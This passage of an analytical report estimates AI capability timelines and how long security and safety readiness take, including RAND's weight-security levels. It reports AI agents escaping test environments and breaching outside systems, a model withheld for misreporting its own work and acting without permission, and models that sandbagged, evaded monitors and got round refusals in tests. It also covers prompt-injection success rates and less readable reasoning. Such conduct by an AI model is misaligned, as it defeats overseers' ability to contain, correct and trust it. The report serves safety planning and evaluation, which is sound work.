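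Public data don't show a change of this size. Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 since August 2025, as iXBT, a Russian technology site, reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are counted. If so, the internal figures are the right ones for C, which concerns what developers can build. The next 30 points take 26 months at 14 points a year, but about 14 months at 1.9 times that rate.

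Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's reservations that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement, and that progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic employees reported that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive on average, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. This caution matters a great deal for forecasts, because with a current uplift of 12x and Kokotajlo's other inputs, the simple formula gives an Automated Coder about four months later, in early 2027.

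The AI Futures Project nevertheless revised its dates within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) read the report as implying that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. That is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance doesn't increase. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The implied speed-up was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

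All of the update's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo forecast a 50% chance of reaching this milestone by the end of 2028. The update focuses on it instead of the Automated Coder. But AI research includes a lot of coding, so it would be odd to expect the researcher in 2027 but the coder only in May 2028.

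The group's methods still give dates more than a year apart. When the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7x speed-up, the median date for the researcher was February 2027. Extending the recent trend in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extrapolating employees' reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028. METR's results on judgment are a reason to take the later dates seriously, since a research milestone depends more on judgment than a coding milestone does.

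Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that many premises of these forecasts are still hotly contested, and that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

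### Expert panels and forecasting platforms

Larger groups of forecasters give much later dates, but for different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in June. The median year for artificial general intelligence was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records on earlier questions. Both figures assume that it arrives before 2100. The survey's definition required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas an Automated Coder only has to replace software engineers at one company.

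Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has two questions with less demanding criteria in some respects. In late July its forecasters expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The second question also includes a test of physical assembly, which has little to do with coding. Both require a public announcement, so a release hold could postpone either Metaculus date without changing C.

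| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Assumption about slowdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's uplift inputs, August 2026 | Automated Coder | May 2028 | Full speed |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None stated |
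| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals in non-physical work | 2050 | None stated, but assumes arrival before 2100 |

An average of these dates would not be a meaningful forecast. The last column also matters, because someone who expects a treaty, a ban or a long company pause should give Metaculus a later date than they would for full-speed development. Using that later date as C and then adding a delay for late safeguards would count some of the slowdown twice.

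None of this explains a difference of two decades, much of which must be real disagreement about how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. The panel also answered before METR's November report, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes conditional questions, about what happens in worlds where some condition holds, from causal ones, about what the condition itself would change. A planner who wants a full-speed forecast needs the causal answer, which is when developers would reach a capability if nobody intervened. A forecaster who only conditions on the absence of a slowdown could give a later date, because worlds in which nobody slows AI down may well be those in which progress was too unremarkable to alarm anyone.

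### How wide the distribution should be

Past forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled that there had been fairly good arguments for expecting an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 fell far short of that, and METR's series passed eight hours about six months later. For 2026, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, well below METR's estimate. Lifland's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he had moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown problems, and in August he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November he expected a harder milestone to be reached in 2027.

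The size of these revisions gives a rough minimum for the uncertainty. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the expected squared change in the mean forecast equals the expected fall in the forecast's variance, so a forecast with a small variance shouldn't move far. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months at the start of 2026. One revision isn't enough to establish a variance, and this one partly reflected a new choice of required horizon, but a standard deviation much below a year and a half for C would still be hard to defend. The 1.2 years in the invented example above was probably too small.

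The distribution should also be lopsided, because C cannot be in the past for a capability nobody has reached, but it could be decades away if progress stalls. Brendan Halstead, one of the August forecasters, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. A normal distribution fitted to those two points would wrongly put over 40% of the probability before the date of the forecast. If the waiting time is instead lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a normal distribution, fitting it to the same points gives a median of late 2028, with the middle half of the probability between mid-2027 and early 2033.

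The November evidence justifies shifting much of that probability earlier, but not discarding the late tail. The evidence of acceleration comes from one company's largely redacted data, and OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person an afternoon. It seems reasonable to keep about a fifth of the probability for the Automated Coder beyond 2029. The early tail matters more for planning safeguards, because the delay can't fall below zero. A developer that prepares for the median date has an even chance of reaching the capability before then.

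## How long adequate security takes to build

If the AI Futures Project is right that developers could build a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, they have about a year to prepare. Security has to come first. Developers need to keep outsiders from stealing the weights and keep AI agents inside their assigned environments. An isolated network helps with both, but protecting weights from the strongest attackers takes buildings, chips and vetted staff, which need years of preparation, while most containment work is software and configuration.

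### RAND's five security levels

Most plans for protecting weights use a scale from a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal a model, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to estimate how feasible each method is for five classes of attacker. It then describes a security level (SL) to match each class.

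| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, updated software, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Tightly restricted access through software that resists copying; two independent layers of defence |
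| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on data leaving the system; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

Each security level includes everything in the levels below it. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, since a thief can ignore a well-guarded copy of the weights and steal a poorly guarded one. Eight of the 38 attack methods were probably feasible only for the top two classes of attacker, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them.

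RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company that completes the SL5 list can therefore plausibly claim to be secure against such an operation, but it can't guarantee that it is.

One of the more contested measures is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Suppose the weights fill five terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second. A thief who defeats every other defence still needs 58 days to copy them, which gives the defenders that long to notice. One megabyte a second is about 170,000 words of English a second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would hardly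 affect legitimate use, while others thought they would badly damage it and still not work.

### What the fifth level requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the top level would involve in practice. It is a first draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. It assumes the attacker is a state operation comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion.

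The design puts training and internal use on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the model weights sit in smaller enclaves that run only approved and signed code. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted physical media. These restrictions could make it infeasible to spread a training run over several sites, or at least require very different methods. Researchers normally write and run code interactively, but they couldn't do so inside an enclave.

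The buildings follow American government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier. They are shielded because spies can recover information from the radio signals computers give off. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, and at least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times. The AI chips must encrypt data passing between them, resist physical tampering and be able to shut out the computer that hosts them.

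The network has no publicly accessible parts, so a company could train a model on it and use the model internally, but could not sell access to the model from that network. RAND likewise concluded that companies need more research before they can serve customers at SL5. If a model requires SL5, the security needed to release it may therefore be ready later than the security needed to train it.

Even if a company protects its weights, a rival can still steal the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to this knowledge and finds 44 ways to steal it. A company can keep its weights in an enclave, but its staff also know its methods and record them in documents and messages, and an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

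### Published lead times

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and warned that parts of it might take years, but gave no schedule. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if the United States suddenly needed to protect AI from hostile states, it would still be "years away" from being able to. Nevo proposed a government programme to coordinate the work over two to three years, which is a planning horizon rather than a completion date. The programme would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites. Full-scale construction would follow only if the pilots succeeded, and would cost tens of billions of dollars.

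Thiergart and colleagues give the most specific dates. The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. A company could only do so in six months if it had already built the facilities, bought the right chips and prepared its organisation, none of which it can do at short notice. Goals set by the people responsible for reaching them tend to be optimistic, and this one also depends on chipmakers and governments that the task force doesn't control.

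Pilot sites could provide some protection earlier. Nevo suggests using them as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be dangerous only after training. But these sites would run finished models, not pretrain new ones, so thieves could still steal the weights during training. Long training runs also regularly save checkpoints, which are portable copies of the unfinished model used to restart training after a fault. Existing standards don't protect these checkpoints sufficiently, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

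### What money can speed up

Money helps most with work that can be split among more people. A company can hire engineers to fix software flaws, pay outsiders to attack its systems, and buy separate computers for its most sensitive models. It can also put up several shielded buildings at the same time. AI may also shorten the software work, as models get better at finding flaws and writing replacement code.

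Chip security is harder to speed up. Designers have to include the security features before the final design goes to the factory, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that these features take years to develop. They found gaps in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which rely on the host computer's processor for some of their protection and whose threat model excludes physical attack. A company that wants suitable chips in 2029 has to persuade its supplier well before then to include the features it needs. It might avoid part of the problem by running only operations that it has verified can't leak data, but this would make its software more complicated.

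Private employers can interview applicants and check lawfully available records, but however much they spend, they can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be enough for SL5, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only governments have the necessary powers, including counterintelligence against foreign infiltration. If so, part of the schedule depends on legislation and on agencies' willingness to help.

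Some of the science needed for adequate security is also missing. Attackers can hide instructions or corrupted examples in the outside data a model learns from, and nobody can yet detect this reliably when the attacker is skilled. The draft standard requires companies to keep outside data in a separate area, screen it and invest in better detection. More funding makes a breakthrough more likely, but its timing would still be unpredictable.

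Companies may not pay for adequate security in any case. *AI Security Priorities* says that each extra layer of protection costs more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the public. Nevo adds that a company that invests heavily alone falls behind rivals that don't. The American standards agency NIST has drafted guidance on AI data-centre security, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note from the law firm Wiley, describes it as voluntary for private companies.

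### How far developers have got

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario had its fictional leading company at SL3 on RAND's security scale by mid-2026. In August 2026, the group doubted that either Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, and the group argued that the companies were not yet secure against their own AI agents, though it was unsure how to count agents on RAND's scale. It added that the companies might rate better if judged only on how well they protect model weights.

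This was an outside judgment, not an audit, and the caveat about weights matters. Anthropic has described limits on the flow of outgoing data, a rule that two people must authorize certain actions, and controls on which software staff computers can run. Similar measures appear in RAND's lists for SL3 and SL4, but Anthropic adopted them under its own standard, ASL-3, which is separate from RAND's SL3. A company can have some SL4 measures and still fall short of SL3, because each level requires every measure on its list.

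### Keeping agents inside their environments

During tests in 2026, agents from several developers accessed outside systems without permission. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, and they expect defences against state attackers to cover much of the problem. Their March draft contains no measures specifically for misaligned models, but some of its general rules would help. For example, experiments designed by a model must run in confined machines with few privileges, away from the weights.

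Agents differ from human insiders in how much access they need and how often their surroundings change. An agent that does AI research has to run code, and developers constantly build new environments to train and test it, any of which may contain a mistake. For example, suppose each environment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having an open route to the internet. If a developer builds a thousand of them, the chance of at least one open route is 63%. Checking each environment more carefully lowers that figure, but blocking outside connections for all of them at a shared boundary is probably safer, because a mistake in one environment then doesn't give an agent a way out. The shared boundary can fail too, and agents that need outside data will still require exceptions.

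The companies' first repairs were much quicker than the SL5 timetable, and the pauses that followed the incidents lasted weeks. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards while its largest reinforcement-learning run was on hold. Anthropic restricted employees' access to one frontier model and used the restriction to continue testing and improve its monitoring and controls, CyberScoop reported.

Those weeks are a poor measure of how long containment takes. A company can resume work once it has fixed the known faults, while slower changes continue. A month without incidents afterwards doesn't prove that the next model will stay contained, because more capable agents may find routes out that earlier ones missed. Containment is best modelled with a new readiness date for each generation of models, with a few weeks or months of work before each one.

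### Anthropic's work in November 2026

Anthropic delayed the start of a pretraining run from November to January 2027 to give security more time, according to Mynavi News (2026). It began to require computing clusters with tightly restricted access for training and running its most sensitive models. It was also replacing outside software with its own wherever possible, and Amodei wrote that Claude had sped up this work.

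Replacing a supplier's software removes one way for attackers to get in. RAND similarly says that at SL5, software should come only from the company itself or an extremely reliable source. But RAND also warns companies at SL1 against writing their own security products, because these companies are more likely to introduce flaws than to remove them. Anthropic is far better equipped than a company at that level, but it still has to review a large amount of new code, some of it written quickly with AI, before it can count the change as an improvement.

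Over the preceding months, Anthropic had moved several dozen technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. Mynavi News reports that it was moving over 100 more, while La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that more than 100 had already moved. La Nación also reports that the company had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, but that total doesn't measure how serious the flaws were or how many remain.

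The six weeks understate the time involved, because staff had been moving for months before the announcement and the delay could still grow. Several months is a better estimate for one substantial round of improvements at a company that already has a large security team. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that this round would bring Anthropic to SL5.

### A range for the security part of the readiness date

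The dates below are inferred from these lead times, not taken from a published forecast. Each range is meant to have about a two-thirds chance of containing the actual date for a leading developer that prioritizes security from the end of 2026.

| Required standard | Security ready | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 for weights, with agents contained | Early 2027 to early 2028 | Engineering staff and thorough checking |
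| SL4 | 2028 to 2030 | Specialised hardware and changes to data centres |
| SL5 | Mid-2029 to end of 2031 | Chips, secure sites, vetting and government help |

The SL3 range is based on a company needing one to four rounds of work like Anthropic's. For SL5, the early end is based on the task force's option being ready by the end of 2028, plus six months to switch it on. The late end starts from the end of 2029 and adds the same six months, plus another year and a half for overruns. The SL4 range has the weakest support because no published schedule covers that level, and it mostly reflects SL4's position between the other two.

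Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher becomes feasible at the end of 2027. If SL3 is enough, security may be ready most of a year early or a few months late. If the model needs SL5, security alone creates a readiness gap of 18 months to four years. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, so on their view the SL5 gap is the relevant one. But when Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

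A developer can start on the slow items (the sites, the chip features and the vetting programme) now, before this disagreement is settled, and decide later whether to use them. If these preparations are complete when tests reveal a dangerous capability, the task force's plan implies a wait of about six months. A developer that starts preparing only after seeing those results will have to wait for years or train the model without the protection.

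## How long testing and safeguards take

Even if a trained model is secure against theft, its developer still has to test what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold, then fix whatever fails and test again. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model has to pass one safety review before staff can use it for practical work and another before outsiders get access. The company acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

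### From a trained model to a decision

Capability tests usually come first, because their results determine how much protection the model needs and when it must be ready. For Astra, OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments. A model reaches the company's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, but during development for one at Critical.

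Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins just after a second model has refused permission for a command. The tested model fails if it tries something similar or looks for a way round the refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, failed in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never failed. In a similar test with access errors and other warnings, Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

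OpenAI required alignment tests before using Astra internally, and initially restricted access before letting staff more generally use it as a coding agent. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders make the final decision to accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

Much of this work can start before the model is finished, but every part of it has a final step that can't.

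| Work | What can start early | What needs the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Containment and monitoring | Nearly all of it, since training depends on it | Checks that it holds against the new model |
| Capability and alignment tests | Writing the tests and trying them on unfinished versions | Final measurements |
| Misuse safeguards | Building classifiers and attacking them with older models | Attacks on the complete system |
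| Outside evaluation | Study of training methods and unfinished versions | Conclusions about the model people will use |
| Repair, retest and sign-off | Agreeing on what counts as a pass | Everything else |

Different teams can run most of the tests at the same time. Repairs are harder to do in parallel, because a change that fixes one fault can bring back another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes regression tests, which check for returning faults by trying jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals) that testers found earlier.

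A failed test can also send the developer back to training. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and because it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI planned to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model, and the resulting model would have to be tested again.

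The number of rounds of repair and retesting matters more than the length of each one. If each round takes six weeks and has an even chance of success, the work takes 12 weeks on average and has a one-in-16 chance of taking more than 24. If a more capable model has only a one-in-four chance of passing each round, the average doubles to 24 weeks and the chance of taking longer than that rises to about a third.

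### How long evaluators have had

More than 100 outside testers had access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before its launch in 2024, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Its head of preparedness replied that automation had helped OpenAI strike "a good balance".

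The best public record of a recent schedule is for OpenAI's Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, which left 27 days to make any changes the finding required. It had begun much of the work earlier, after the Hugging Face break-in, but in mid-August a significant number of workloads were still waiting for more secure environments.

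New tests can also be ready within weeks. After the break-in, OpenAI built one that gives a model extremely hard hacking problems and plants a second answer in the surrounding test system, where the model is not supposed to look. Sol made a substantial attack on the planted answers in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. The results appeared in the September system card, so the company designed and ran the test in under two months.

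That speed may have left little time for checking. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's warnings that observing no failures proves little. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company take much longer. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, mainly to measure how fast the company's research was moving. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to test four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

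- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate provocation do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Four months from the signing is mid-March 2027, more than six months after Astra's release. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that they have less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

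OpenAI withdrew Astra's planned successor less than a month after releasing Astra. A company that works at this speed can't give every new model a four-month outside assessment before release. Evaluators could assess the methods that several models share and run a shorter check on each model, but someone would then have to decide when a new model differs enough to need another full assessment.

### Building and attacking misuse safeguards

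To build a misuse classifier, a developer collects examples of harmful and harmless exchanges and trains the classifier to estimate how likely a new exchange is to be harmful. The developer then sets a threshold above which the system blocks an exchange, has people attack the system, and adds each successful attack to the examples.

A classifier's threshold takes time to get right because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it catches 99 of the 100 dangerous ones but flags about 10,000 harmless ones. A developer that blocks every flagged request will annoy a lot of legitimate users, many of them probably security researchers or biologists. If it raises the threshold to spare them, it lets more attacks through. Anthropic held releases in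 November to wait for improvements in its classifiers.

How strong a safeguard looks depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI systems, measured resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded against Sol in an estimated 27.0% of cases and against Astra, with safeguards on, in 8.5%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 88% of the time against Sol and 45% against Astra. The true figures would be lower if a few easy scenarios account for most of the successes, and higher if attackers learn from their failures. A readiness standard therefore has to specify how much effort the safeguard must withstand.

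The improvement also looks smaller in Gray Swan's test than in OpenAI's own. On OpenAI's automated test, resistance to the same kind of attack rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18. Gray Swan's figures imply that an attack's chance of success per attempt fell by a factor of about 3.5. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and bases its internal test on the same system, so its models are very likely to do better on that test. This is a good argument for spending time on outside tests, even when the internal results look excellent.

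### Making a safety case

A developer can have many test results and still not know whether to go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the method to decisions about development as well as deployment.

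*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer might make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Inability is the easiest to argue, but the argument no longer holds once models are capable enough. OpenAI can hardly argue that a model it has rated Critical is unable to cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks, so it has to rely on controls or trust.

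On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

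The guidelines call for developers to penalise models that exploit their test environments, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and set limits on models' recognition of tests beyond which a run can't continue. They also call for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and for any objections to be put in writing. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out that they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. thezvi considered the list a big improvement on current practice but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He was partly worried about the reliance on listing risks, since a developer can address every listed risk and still have missed one.

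This short example uses OpenAI's published results, but the argument is invented, not OpenAI's. Suppose the company has to decide whether to continue a training run.

The claim is that if agents escape from their environment, staff will stop them before they break into anyone else's systems.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the July incident with its new monitoring in place. The monitors sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. In a real incident in September, a model in training reached the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't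 establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that the company can then cut off a model's output within 35 seconds. On these figures, escaped agents would have about an hour before OpenAI stopped them.

The weakest assumption is that the next model will be as slow and as visible as the agents in July. There is a reasonable margin on speed, since the model would have to work roughly 30 times as fast to finish a similar break-in within the hour. Visibility is the bigger problem, because OpenAI built these monitors after the July incident. The engineers knew what they were trying to catch, and the recorded agents never had to hide from the monitors, so the replay doesn't test the monitors against a model that tries to avoid them. OpenAI could improve the case by telling a model to evade the monitors and measuring how often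 it succeeds.

### Why testing gets harder

OpenAI has run tests of that sort on Astra. When asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. It could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform in tests, without being detected. OpenAI got these results largely by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and in its other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules. But developers have to allow for the ability even if they never see a model use it unprompted. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose poor scores on dangerous tasks couldn't be taken as evidence of safety, because it might be able to sandbag.

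Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has retired two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models do so well on them, and Astra now scores 99.99% on a test of whether users can override a developer's instructions. METR has the same problem measuring time horizons. Once every new model passes a test, someone has to write a harder one, often with longer tasks that take more time to build, run and check.

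Even a perfect score only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At a million runs a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures daily. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers need about three million runs without a failure. Those runs also have to resemble real use, and the hacking test with the planted answers covered only two kinds of target.

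Models that recognise tests make this worse. Forkast reports that Apollo found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. If a model recognised a random 41% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, testers would see only 59% of the failures they would otherwise see, and they could correct for that. But recognition probably isn't random. If a model mostly recognises the tests with the highest stakes, the results of those tests are the least reliable, and no simple correction will work.

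Developers have relied heavily on monitoring chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers, because a model that plans to cheat may write down the plan. Monitorability is how well monitors can catch bad behaviour from this reasoning and from the model's actions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding of a "substantial decrease" for monitoring based on written reasoning. Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol did, and is less likely to write anything that would reveal bad behaviour. Monitoring actions alone worked better on Astra than on Sol, according to Forkast, but a plan is usually easier to stop before the model acts on it.

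This makes some of the alignment results harder to interpret. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks and, using the model's chain of thought to decide what to flag, found about 53% fewer flags for serious misalignment than with Sol. If Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's, some of that drop may reflect only what Astra leaves out. The same caveat applies to the hacking test, where the rate of speculation about contacting other agents fell from 43% to under 4%. Other results don't have this weakness. In simulated office work, for example, Astra caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorized purchases or leaked data in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol, without the usual instructions on when to ask for approval.

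Better engineering can prevent some loss of monitorability. If an automatic grader has access to a model's reasoning during training, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. OpenAI's policy is to prevent this, but it discovered that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning of several recent models to graders. It found little sign of damage, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly supported that conclusion. Even without such accidents, nobody knows how to guarantee that a more capable model's reasoning will remain informative.

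OpenAI wants the industry to make further progress conditional on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with the first threshold based on this condition. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI's reason for starting there is that models become harder to track as they become more capable.

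### Work without a completion date

Developers can schedule most of the tasks in this section. Engineers can move training to more secure environments, build classifiers and test them with attacks, fix known jailbreaks and extend monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. These tasks overrun, but they get closer to completion as people work on them.

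Other parts of a safety case depend on discoveries. Nobody knows how to show that a capable model isn't sandbagging, that it will behave as well when it detects no signs of testing, or that its successors' reasoning will stay readable. As with detecting corrupted training data, adding researchers, perhaps including AI systems, makes a discovery more likely but doesn't make its timing predictable.

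If readiness requires one of these discoveries, the distribution of S changes shape. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a problem is solvable, and if it is, researchers have a 30% chance of solving it in each year that it remains open. Starting from the end of 2026, the median wait is about two years and nine months, and there is a 20% chance that the problem is never solved.

If a capability becomes feasible at the end of 2027 and this problem is the only thing holding up readiness, the readiness gap has a 59% chance of exceeding one year and a 29% chance of exceeding five. A normal distribution with the same chance of a gap longer than one year and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, as in the earlier example, would put the chance of a gap longer than five years below 1%. A planner who models research delays like construction delays will therefore be roughly right about short delays but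 greatly underestimate the chance of long ones.

Two years of steady building bring a secure data centre closer to completion, whereas in the research example, two years without a solution raise the chance that the problem is unsolvable from 20% to 34%, and five years raise it to 60%. The median date for a solution also moves further away the longer the problem stays unsolved.

A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing a standard that doesn't depend on the missing discovery. It can allow a model to work only in closed environments, limit what it may do, or rely on monitoring its actions. These controls are mostly engineering, so the developer can schedule them, but they make the model less useful and may fail with a much more capable one. The developer can also accept the risk. OpenAI calls the monitorability of written reasoning a core goal of its research, but it released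 Astra after finding that monitorability had declined. If OpenAI had required Astra's reasoning to be at least as easy to monitor as Sol's, the model would not have been ready in September 2026, and OpenAI could not have said when it would be.

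## How long releases and training runs have been held back so far

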